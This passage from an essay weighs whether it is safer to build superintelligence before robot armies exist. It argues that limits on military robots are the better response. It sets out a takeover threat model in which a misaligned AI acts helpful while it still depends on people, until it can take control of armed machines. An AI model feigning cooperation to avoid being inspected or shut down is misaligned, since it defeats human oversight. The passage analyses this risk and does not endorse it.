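Someone who takes the mixed case seriously might draw the more drastic conclusion that it is safer to build superintelligence before robot armies exist. A superintelligence that arrived while soldiers were human and people still ran the power stations would have to bargain, persuade or wait, which would give people time to inspect it, make deals with it or shut it down. One that arrived twenty years later might take control of millions of armed machines on its first day.

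The comparison is sound, but it is a poor reason to hurry. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and enough robots to replace people in 2036, the AI would need people for six years. Building superintelligence in 2028 instead might extend this to eight years, but we would lose two years of work on how to align it. Delaying the robots until 2038 would also give eight years, without losing any of that work. The argument therefore better supports limits on military robots, although a delay needs agreement between rival states, whereas a company can decide to hurry by itself.

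Hurrying might not even gain the two years. A superintelligence would be very good at designing factories, and governments would want those factories, so the robots would come sooner too. If Yudkowsky is right about how capable it would be, it might depend on people for only a week.

The years of dependence are also useful only if people suspect something is wrong, and a misaligned AI would have a strong reason to be helpful during them. In both *AI 2027* and the Sable story, people spend that period building the robots.
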